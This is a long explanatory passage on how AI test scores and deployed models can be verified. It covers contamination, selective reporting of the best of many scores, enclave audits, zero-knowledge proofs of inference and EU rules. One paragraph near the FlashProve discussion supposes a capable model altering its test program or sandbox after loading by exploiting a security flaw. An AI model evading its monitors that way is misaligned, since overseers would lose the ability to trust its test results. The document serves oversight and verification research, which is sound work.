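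The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test, at most 0.04%. Scores also collapsed when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. The scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

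It is unclear how far these results carry over to leading models. The largest model in the study had 344 million weights, and 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text, a far larger share than a leaked test is likely to make up in a commercial model's training data. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

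An evaluator who suspects contamination can reword the questions and see whether the score drops. This catches a model that memorised exact copies but can miss one trained on paraphrases. The proofs of absence described earlier do not help, because they reveal the questions to the developer. The safest option is to use questions that no developer has received.

### Choosing the best of many scores

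Secret questions do not stop a developer from taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and then choose which one to list publicly. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 if the Arena's separate leaderboard for images is included. Singh and colleagues write the advantage as an inequality:

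E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_N)] > E[S_k]

S₁ to S_N are the measured scores of the N versions, and E is the average over many repetitions. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest score is on average higher than the score of any one version chosen in advance. Suppose the hospital developer has 27 versions that would each get 90% of X-rays right in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 2,000 fresh images. The highest score would average about 91.3%.

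Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. On the Arena's scale, a gap of 38 points means users would prefer the higher-scoring model about 55% of the time. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

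Private testing also gave developers more questions to train on. A developer that connects its model to the Arena through its own service can keep every question sent to that model. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of Arena questions, while a model trained with no Arena data won 23.5%. The extra data helped little with other tasks. Keeping the exact questions secret therefore protects a test less if the developer has already seen thousands of similar ones.

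Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once. A double-blind test needs a similar rule, since a developer could also test many versions and publish only the best score. A transparency log could help enforce this rule if the parties register each test before it starts.

### Attestable Audits

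*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage protocol that uses such a log. The developer keeps its weights secret, the auditor shares its test only with a regulator, and both use someone else's machines. Before the audit, the auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the scoring code.

In the first stage, which is optional, the developer makes a smaller version of the model:

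1. An enclave starts and publishes an attestation report.
2. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it.
3. The enclave quantises the model and sends the smaller version back in encrypted form.
4. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions and posts it to the log.

The second stage is the audit:

1. A fresh enclave starts and publishes its report.
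2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents the uploaded code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
4. The enclave produces one overall result, signs a statement that links it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and posts the statement to the log.

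In the third stage, an enclave runs the model for users. It fetches the audit statements from the log and stops if the loaded model's hash doesn't match them. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's question, the answer and the audit result. A user could later show this statement to a regulator.

Releasing only one overall result keeps the log short and protects the secrets. A developer who could see which questions the model got wrong could learn something about the test, and would learn even more from the model's full answers.

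#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, whose enclaves use only the main processor. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), a summarisation test and ToxicChat (which tests for harmful replies). The model and benchmarks were all public, so the prototype had no real secrets to protect. The researchers also ran the same tests without an enclave for comparison.

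| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, quantised model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, quantised model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, quantised model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, model not quantised | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the audit in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 on the GPU). At these speeds, a test of one million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

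Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave was about 10% slower than the same four cores without protection, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and leave half of its cores outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not test this. The overhead may be even lower, since Asad and Grunseid measured a much smaller slowdown on newer protected GPUs, although they tested training rather than inference.

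The first stage lets a developer deploy the full model and present the audit of the smaller, quantised one as a valid approximation. The signed statement shows that the smaller model came from the full one, which would fill the gap in record-keeping that Liu and Tsai found in quantised models on Hugging Face. It does not show that the two behave alike, so an auditor who needs to know what the full model can do should test that model. On MMLU, the quantised model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%. Some of this difference comes from chance and from other settings, since the quantised model's three runs ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. On ToxicChat, the models gave toxic answers at nearly the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%.

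An enclave also runs the scoring code exactly as the auditor wrote it, including any mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used testing program that made it mark about 30% of the official MATH solutions as wrong. An attested test with that program would have produced a valid signature on a score that was too low.

Schnabl and colleagues also considered what happens if one make of enclave is insecure. The parties could repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers, and a sceptical user could then rely on the result from whichever manufacturer they trust. But every extra enclave receives the weights and the questions, so a single insecure chip could leak both.

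### The 2024 pilot with public data

The other main line of work began in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, open-source software for running calculations on data that stays under its owner's control. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

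The pilot mostly tested whether two organisations could agree on a calculation that neither could fully inspect. A researcher cannot easily write a test for a model they have never seen, so each organisation published a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. In the hospital case, the developer could publish a mock model that accepts an X-ray of the right size and returns a random probability of tuberculosis. The evaluator could then write and debug the scoring code before anyone uploads real weights.

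Once the code worked on the mocks, the researcher submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the secrets and who could see the results. Staff at both organisations read the code, checked the enclave and approved the run. The enclave then received the encrypted model and data, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds went on moving files and running the test. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving code for a test with five rows of data. Participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like the lock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection. The evaluator could also see the full design of the model. This did no harm with GPT-2, but a company would want to keep the design of its latest model secret.

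### The 2026 tests of a secret model

The first double-blind tests with real secrets on both sides followed two years later, according to the organisations involved. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its smaller and cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in this way.

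OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes evaluations first by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and then by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things. Singapore's institute used its own unreleased prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

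#### From one owner's secrets to two

An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that runs the machine, but a double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each reads the program, checks by attestation that the enclave is running it, and then enters their balance.

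This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. A developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's scoring code. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side redact parts of its code. The procedure, which uses PySyft, is as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party requests an attestation report and checks it.
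3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions.
4. Each party uploads its weights or questions and its code, with any secret parts redacted.
5. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

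Redacted code could do anything, including copying the questions to the developer. An allowlist, or list of permitted functions, guards against this. Even a model with a secret design runs on basic steps such as adding or multiplying blocks of numbers, which developers usually call from open-source libraries. None of these steps can open a network connection. A tool in the enclave checks that the redacted lines call only functions on the list and reports this to the evaluator. The evaluator would then see most of the program, with a few lines blacked out and an assurance that those lines only do arithmetic.

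An allowlist limits where data can go but not what the results contain. If an evaluator's hidden code could read the weights, it could return some of them disguised as scores, using only permitted arithmetic. In the Gemini tests, Google's server program ran the model inside the enclave, so the evaluators' code should only have been able to send prompts and receive answers. Organisations that give the scoring code deeper access to the model would also need to agree on a fixed format for the results.

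#### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Google ran Gemini with some proprietary code because replacing it all with functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code, and the allowlist did not cover all of it. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it. The participants tried the enclave and the approval process with real secrets, but no one has yet fully tested the redaction method.

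The enclave also had the two weaknesses described earlier. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote software that nobody outside could read, and vouched for the enclave. The evaluators were hiding their questions from Google itself, so they had less reason for reassurance than customers of a neutral cloud company, who may be reassured that the company would need the chip maker's help to break into an enclave. Google also had physical access to the machines, and attacks such as TEE.fail need no help from the chip maker.

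Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, and doing so would have risked a scandal for very little gain. A government that tests models with classified questions could not rely on that reasoning. It could ask for an enclave on a third party's cloud, as in the 2024 pilot, where Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator. The developer would then have to send its weights and private code to a competitor's data centre, protected only by the enclave.

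The technical report does not give Gemini's scores, the number of prompts or the running time. Its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA description of the H100, not from a measurement during the tests. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them themselves, and OpenMined says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The evaluators learned as much about the model from its answers as any paying user would, which most developers would probably accept.

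Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing speed. They also want to use more than one GPU. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights would fill the memory of 25 GPUs like the one in the tests, and the enclave would have to encrypt all traffic between them.

They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of highly capable models, because if a model tried to alter its test program or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This seems doubtful for the kind of enclave they describe, because it hashes software only as it loads. A model that found a security flaw might be able to change the code afterwards, as an administrator with remote access could. A reliable alarm would need continuous checks during the test.

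The detailed accounts of the Gemini tests come from organisations that took part in them, and Google is also among OpenMined's early funders. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators more generally as working without uniform rules and having less power than AI companies, and says they may have conflicts of interest. Double-blind testing reduces the power imbalance because evaluators no longer have to reveal their questions to get access. But the developer still decides whether to take part, which model to upload and how much of its code to show.

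### Test data that cannot leave a hospital

Medical evaluators often face a stricter version of the problem, because the law may prevent them from sending patients' records elsewhere. MLCommons runs a platform called MedPerf that sends the model to each hospital instead. The hospital runs the model on its own patients' records, which never leave the building, and shares only the results. A developer could learn, for example, that its model finds 93% of tuberculosis cases at one hospital and 71% at another, a difference that a single pooled score would not show.

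This protects the patients but not the developer, whose weights would be stored on every participating hospital's computers. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has since tested encrypted medical imaging models inside an enclave on Google's cloud, the same type of service that hosted the Gemini tests. Without an enclave, the developer also has to trust each hospital to run the test correctly. A hospital that ran an old version of the model by mistake, or mixed up its labels, would report a wrong score, and nobody else could check the score without seeing the patients' records.

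## Proving a test score and tying it to the model in use

A developer that is allowed to see the test questions can prove its score to others without an enclave. It can run the test on its own machines and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the answers. If it later attaches similar proofs to the answers it gives users, they can check that they are using the model that was tested.

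### From single answers to one score

An early system of this kind, which worked for many types of model, comes from South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer works as follows:

1. It converts the model into a circuit and generates two keys, a large one for producing proofs and a small one for checking them.
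2. It runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and saves each question with its answer.
3. For each question, it proves that weights with a published hash give the saved answer.
4. It packages the proofs with the hash and publishes them.

The simplest package contains all the proofs and all the answers. Anyone can then recompute the score or calculate other measures, such as the error rates for men and women. But a competitor could also train a copycat model on the answers. To prevent this, the developer can instead publish one proof that all the individual proofs are valid, that they refer to the same weights, and that a certain number of answers match the answer key. Outsiders then learn only the total, so they can't look for weaknesses that it hides. Somebody also has to check the code that counts the correct answers.

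Proving was slow in 2024. A small image classifier with about 20,000 weights took 3.1 seconds per image, so a test on the evaluator's 2,000 X-rays would have taken about an hour and 45 minutes. A language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, for a single token, and its proving key took up 219 gigabytes. Proving 2,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take one machine 64 days. An image generator with four times as many weights needed only 142 seconds, because proving time depends on the number of operations, and the language model used its weights more often. Checking a proof took less than three seconds, even for the language model.

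The developer can use the model's answers before the proofs are ready. Running the model produces everything the prover needs, so the developer can generate the proofs later and on many machines at once, even for a long reply in which each token depends on the ones before it.

### Letting the auditor choose the question

When a developer proves a test score, the developer has chosen what to measure. ZkAudit, the system from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* described in the opening section, lets an auditor choose instead. The developer first commits to the data and the weights and proves the training. The auditor then picks a function F, and the developer publishes F(data, weights) with a proof.

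In the hospital case, F could be the model's accuracy on X-rays that the auditor supplies. It could also be the difference between the model's accuracy on those X-rays and on the training images, which would reveal whether the model had memorised its training data. A proof about the weights alone could not establish that difference.

The developer must commit to the dataset and model before it learns F. Otherwise, it could prepare ones that give a favourable answer. After committing, it cannot change either to suit F. The proofs are files that anyone can check later, so a regulator need not rely on the auditor's word.

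The developer still has to read each requested function F before running it, because a function that returned the first million weights would also be valid. The developer can refuse a request, but outsiders then have to judge whether it did so to protect a secret or to avoid an embarrassing answer. An agreed list of permitted functions would make refusals easier to interpret. ZkAudit is also limited to small models because proving the whole training run takes so much computation.

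### Choosing a favourable test

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of a score is only as useful as the test behind it. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in the long run, and its developer draws up 20 tests of 200 questions each. By luck alone, the best of the 20 scores would average about 85%, and the developer could produce a sound proof of that score.

A developer can also choose how the test is run, for example by trying many wordings of the instructions or giving the model several attempts at each question. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then counting a problem as solved when any of five attempts succeeds raises the expected score to 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The developer can also test many versions of the model, as in the Chatbot Arena case, and prove only the best version's score.

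Private tests make the choice harder to detect. With the system of South and colleagues, a developer could prove a score on a test that it never publishes and identifies only by its hash. They point out that such a score is uninformative by itself. Proving scores for two models on the same hashed test is more useful because customers can see whether the newer model did better, though the developer might have trained that model on the test.

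Committing to a test plan beforehand closes off most of these choices. A sensible order would be:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It posts the test plan to a transparency log. The plan specifies the bank of questions, the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring code.
3. An evaluator, or a public random number that did not exist until then, picks the questions from the bank.
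4. The developer proves the score. The hash of the plan is part of the public statement, so the proof works only for a test that followed the plan.

If a developer registers 20 plans and publishes one score, everyone can see that 19 scores are missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials in public for much the same reason.

A developer could still test many versions privately and register a plan only for the best one. Using new questions in the registered test removes much of the benefit, because a version that scored best by luck will not usually be lucky again. The developer could still gain from training on thousands of similar questions. If it supplied the question bank, it could also have trained on those questions, so somebody else should write them and keep them private until the weights are fixed.

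### When a person or a laboratory does the grading

A score on a multiple-choice test is easy to prove, because the scoring program only compares each answer with the key. South and colleagues consider a proof for programming tests possible but much more difficult. The developer would have to prove that the model wrote the code token by token and that the code then ran correctly.

Many answers need a grader outside the computer. Cryptographers call such a source an oracle, and model it as a function f that a program can query without seeing how it works. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The conclusion depends on a doctor's judgement, and the employer wants evidence for it but has no right to see the records. Another example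 is an AI-designed drug whose properties only a laboratory test can confirm. A buyer given a sample could repeat the test, but could also work out the drug's secret structure.

In both cases, the claim has the form "there is a secret w such that D, which can query f, accepts x and w". x is the published conclusion, w is the medical record or the molecule, and D is the checking procedure. In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues proved that there is no general method for proving such claims in zero knowledge.

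#### Why the verifier must learn the secret

The argument uses an imaginary table with m columns and one row for every string of m bits. Each cell holds a random 0 or 1, and anyone can ask the oracle for a cell's value by giving the row's label and the column. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. In the drug example, a label is the structure of a molecule, a column is a laboratory test, and a zero means that the molecule passed.

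With m = 20 there are about a million rows, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being all zeros. About 37% of such tables therefore have no all-zero row, and the claim is false for those tables.

Suppose a cheating prover picks a random row in one of these tables, pretends that it contains only zeros, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. The verifier receives the same messages that an honest prover would send if the claim were true. The pretended table differs from the real one only in the chosen row, so the verifier can catch the cheat only by querying the oracle about a cell in that row. That query requires the row's label, which is the secret. Any protocol that reliably catches cheats therefore lets the verifier learn the secret from an honest prover too.

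More computing time does not help either side. Debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, also does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can pass it to the judge, and if only the honest one knows it, the same impossibility applies.

The proof holds in the random oracle model, where the oracle's answers are random but fixed. Doctors and laboratories do not answer at random. The theorem rules out a single method that would work for all checks, but a check in which the verifier's questions reveal nothing about the secret might still have a zero-knowledge proof.

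#### Signed judgements

The problem disappears if the oracle signs each answer together with the question. The verifier then does not need to query the oracle, and checking a signature is an ordinary computation. The prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds correctly signed answers and that they support the conclusion. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every such computation if secure hash functions exist, and that checking the proof is fast.

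Suppose the hospital developer's model also writes a short report on each X-ray, and a radiologist rates each report as acceptable or not. The radiologist could sign each rating together with the X-ray and the report. The developer could then prove that 1,840 of 2,000 reports were acceptable without publishing any of them. The radiologist would still see every report, and everyone would have to trust the radiologist to sign only honest opinions and keep the signing key safe.

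Unlike the oracle in the theorem, people may also answer the same question differently on another day, so a developer could submit a doubtful report twice and use only the better rating. The radiologist could prevent this by signing each rating together with the test plan's hash and a serial number, which would make a second rating of the same report recognisable.

Tests of language models often use another AI model as the grader, in which case no outside judgement is needed. The developer can also commit to the grader's weights and prove that each grade was computed correctly, though this takes more computation. Alternatively, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could run the grader and sign its answers.

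### Checking which model answers users

A proved score is of little use to a patient if the clinic runs a different model. Anchuri and colleagues mention a deliberate form of this, called fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. The remedy is verifiable inference, which is evidence that a particular output came from a particular committed model.

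South and colleagues use the same keys and hash for the test and for later answers. The provider could prove every answer before anyone acts on it, which would suit high-risk decisions, or answer immediately and supply the proof minutes or hours later. The option that takes the least computation is a challenge, in which a user or auditor picks an answer the provider has already given and demands a proof for it. The provider fails the challenge if it cannot produce a proof that matches the published hash.

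Random challenges give a statistical guarantee. If a provider sends 5% of its requests to a cheaper model, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of those requests. The provider must not know in advance which requests will be challenged, and refusing a challenge must count as a failure.

#### FlashProve

By 2026, proofs of inference had become fast enough for much larger language models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete replies at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, or 1,855 tokens a minute with the work spread over several machines. In November, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that they tested on the 400-billion-weight model Llama 4 Maverick.

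Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements. With FlashProve, one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens a second. The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. A user downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

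Proving took about 72 times as long per GPU as the model takes to read a prompt, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The ratio would probably be smaller for requests with long replies, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes its reply one token at a time. A clinic that asked 1,000 questions a day would download about 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend almost five hours checking them. Checking a random sample would make more sense.

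FlashProve comes with two proof-checking programs. Its designers wrote one in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, and used Lean to prove that it accepts only statements the security theorem covers. The other, written in C++, is faster but lacks that guarantee, though the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so a person has to compare them.

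#### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and many conversations are far longer. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, hides the weights but not the architecture, and requires the model to choose its words without randomness. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

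The largest obstacle to using FlashProve on a commercial service is that its proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers serve models with floating-point numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's choices at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version and prove its test score on that version too. FlashProve also has a looser setting that accepts some deviations, but a proof made with it does not establish how the provider generated the text.

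A user must also get the model's commitment from somebody other than the service they are checking. Otherwise a dishonest provider could publish the commitment of a cheap model under the name of an expensive one. An evaluator who reports a proved test score can help by publishing the commitment next to it. If a proof covers only some of a reply's tokens, the others remain unchecked. FlashProve's main benchmark covered one generated token per request, although checking all of them made no measurable difference to its speed.

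Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one offered to the public, and that security teams could use it to detect a compromised server. Neither use exists yet, and according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

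Several methods avoid most of the cost of a full proof by checking less, or by letting the verifier see more.

#### Proving a sample of the layers

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider first commits to the values that pass between all the blocks of the model. The provider then proves only the first and last blocks and a few others that the verifier picks at random. For Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, proving five of 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds. Only three of those five were picked at random, so a single false block between the first and last would go undetected about 98% of the time. Lim and Yong do not claim that such a small sample authenticates a whole answer, or that their system is zero-knowledge.

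If a hash of the provider's own messages decides which blocks to check, a dishonest provider can keep making small changes until the sample misses the false block. This attack took 12.5 milliseconds in a test, so the choice of blocks has to come from outside, for instance from a public source of random numbers.

#### Following one path through the network

The sampled check by Anchuri and colleagues, mentioned in the opening section, uses the fact that each value inside a network depends on values in the layer before:

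a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

Here a_j is the value of one unit, the a_i are the values of the units feeding into it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. If two units with values 2 and 3 feed into a third through weights 0.5 and 1, the third must have the value 0.5·2 + 1·3 = 4.

The provider commits to all these values. The verifier checks the value of a random unit in the output layer, then of one of the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input. Checking scattered units would work less well, because a substitute model's values usually differ noticeably only in the later layers. A path back to the input always includes those layers and ends at an input that the provider cannot change.

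In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check exposed every substitute model that behaved very differently from the real one, and several attempts to forge a consistent record failed. But the evidence is only experimental, and the method is meant to detect only models whose behaviour differs substantially. It also reveals some of the weights and internal values to the verifier, which a company with a secret model would want to avoid.

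#### Repeating the calculation

A verifier with the weights can run the model again on the same input, allowing for the rounding differences discussed under training. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes several ways to do this efficiently. One, TOPLOC, records 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which a verifier can compare with the values from its own run. Another, DiFR, almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version with its weights reduced to 4 bits. These methods require the weights, the full text of the input and often the random seed, none of which customers of a closed model have.

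*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, proposes devices on a data centre's network cables that record the traffic. The operator commits to its records, and computers without an outside connection repeat a random sample of the calculations. The plan keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve in case they become the better choice.

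#### Hidden tokens as a fingerprint

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) add a few secret tokens to the user's prompt. The user sends the prompt in a protected form, for example through multi-party computation, so the provider cannot tell which tokens are secret. These tokens do not affect the answer, and a trusted party has already calculated the scores the real model gives for them. If the provider's scores differ, it used another model.

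Running the real model on the same tokens in batches of different sizes changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. With three tokens, the fingerprint therefore detects even slight changes to the weights, which the path check does not guarantee. However, a provider could skip part of the prompt. If it dropped one random token from a 100-token prompt, all three secret tokens would remain 97% of the time, but it would save very little work. If it dropped half the tokens, it would pass about one time in eight. The method also assumes that the weights are public and that the user already relies on private computation, which is slow.

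| Method | What the verifier sees | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof (FlashProve) | The architecture, but not the weights | Nothing in the covered tokens, apart from flaws in the proof system or code |
| Sampled layers (Lim and Yong) | Proofs of a few blocks, without a promise of secrecy | Cheating confined to a few blocks |
| Sampled path (Anchuri and colleagues) | Some weights and internal values | A substitute that behaves much like the real model |
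| Repeating the calculation | Everything | Cheating in answers that nobody repeats |
| Hidden tokens (Pal and colleagues) | Public weights and the model's scores | Skipping a small part of the prompt |

### The system around the weights

A commitment to the weights covers only one part of the system that users talk to. The provider may add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the model sees a question. It may also retrieve documents from a database, call tools such as a search engine, shorten the conversation or limit how long the model reasons. Another model may then block or rewrite the answer.

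Suppose the hospital developer's model is a language model that can read images. During the test, it is instructed to report any possible sign of tuberculosis. In the clinic, somebody changes the instructions to report tuberculosis only when the signs are clear, because doctors complained about false alarms. The model now misses more cases. A proof that the committed weights produced the answers would still be valid, and if it didn't reveal the instructions, the doctors would have no way to notice the change.

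The developer can reduce this gap by committing to the configuration along with the weights and using that joint commitment for both testing and clinical use. Song's FlashProve-Next uses a joint commitment that covers the weights as the provider runs them, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token, all of which can stay secret. The proof fails if the provider swaps the system prompt.

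The proof also covers ordinary floating-point arithmetic, allowing for a small rounding error in each operation. This solves a compatibility problem and also prevents a leak of secret information. If rounding sometimes prevented an honest provider from proving an answer, each failure would reveal a little about the hidden calculation, and an observer could collect many failures.

The drawbacks are a weaker guarantee and slow proofs. The prover checks random pieces of the calculation, and at the default setting a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, without detection. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, exceed that limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. In a version with fewer samples, proving a reply from a model with 600 million weights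 took 450 seconds on one GPU, and about 570 seconds in total, roughly 100 times as long as generating the reply. In a separate test with still fewer samples, the verifier accepted the honest reply and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including one with an altered system prompt. The faster version does not yet have a complete proof that it is zero-knowledge.

Other parts of the system need their own commitments. FlashProve-Next does not yet cover separate models that filter answers or summarise the main model's reasoning, though Song notes that a provider could commit to each one. For a medical database that changes every week, the provider could post a new Merkle root to a log with each update and prove which documents the model received. Tools run by other companies are harder to verify, because a proof can show what a search engine returned but not whether it was true. MIRI's design also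 checks scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps, and would permit only those on an approved list.

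## Laws, auditors and agreements that could rely on these proofs

In all the methods described so far, an institution that the developer does not control must do part of the work. A dataset's hash is useless if nobody compares it with the data, and random sampling fails if the developer picks the sample.

| Job | What a dishonest developer could do if it held the job |
|---|---|
| Hold the commitments and record when each one arrived | Post a clean commitment just before an audit |
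| Set the expected values, such as the enclave's measurement, the tolerance for rounding differences and the test plan | Approve a program that leaks data, or a tolerance wide enough to hide cheating |
| Choose the samples | Cheat only in the parts that nobody will check |
| Challenge the answers of the model in use | Pick answers that it can prove |
| Act on a failed check | Abandon the run and retry until one passes |

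Whoever holds the commitments needs very little storage, but the developer has to keep the data, the salts and, for replay, the checkpoints. If the developer deletes them, nobody can open the commitments, so a rule that requires commitments must also set how long developers keep these records.

Failed checks need a rule too, because honest developers sometimes fail them. In the worst case that Su and colleagues measured, 1.1% of honest segments failed. At that rate, an auditor who replayed 50 honest segments would reject at least one about 42% of the time. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a single failure leads to a second replay, an investigation or a fine.

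### What the law asks for now

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the requirement covers models released in the EU since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content for a summary. For example, providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the 10% of web domains from which they scraped the most content. A newspaper could learn from this that its website was a source, but not which articles the provider took. The provider writes the summary itself, and nothing ties it cryptographically to the model's weights.

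The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations also relies on the provider's own count. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to question these statements. Its AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

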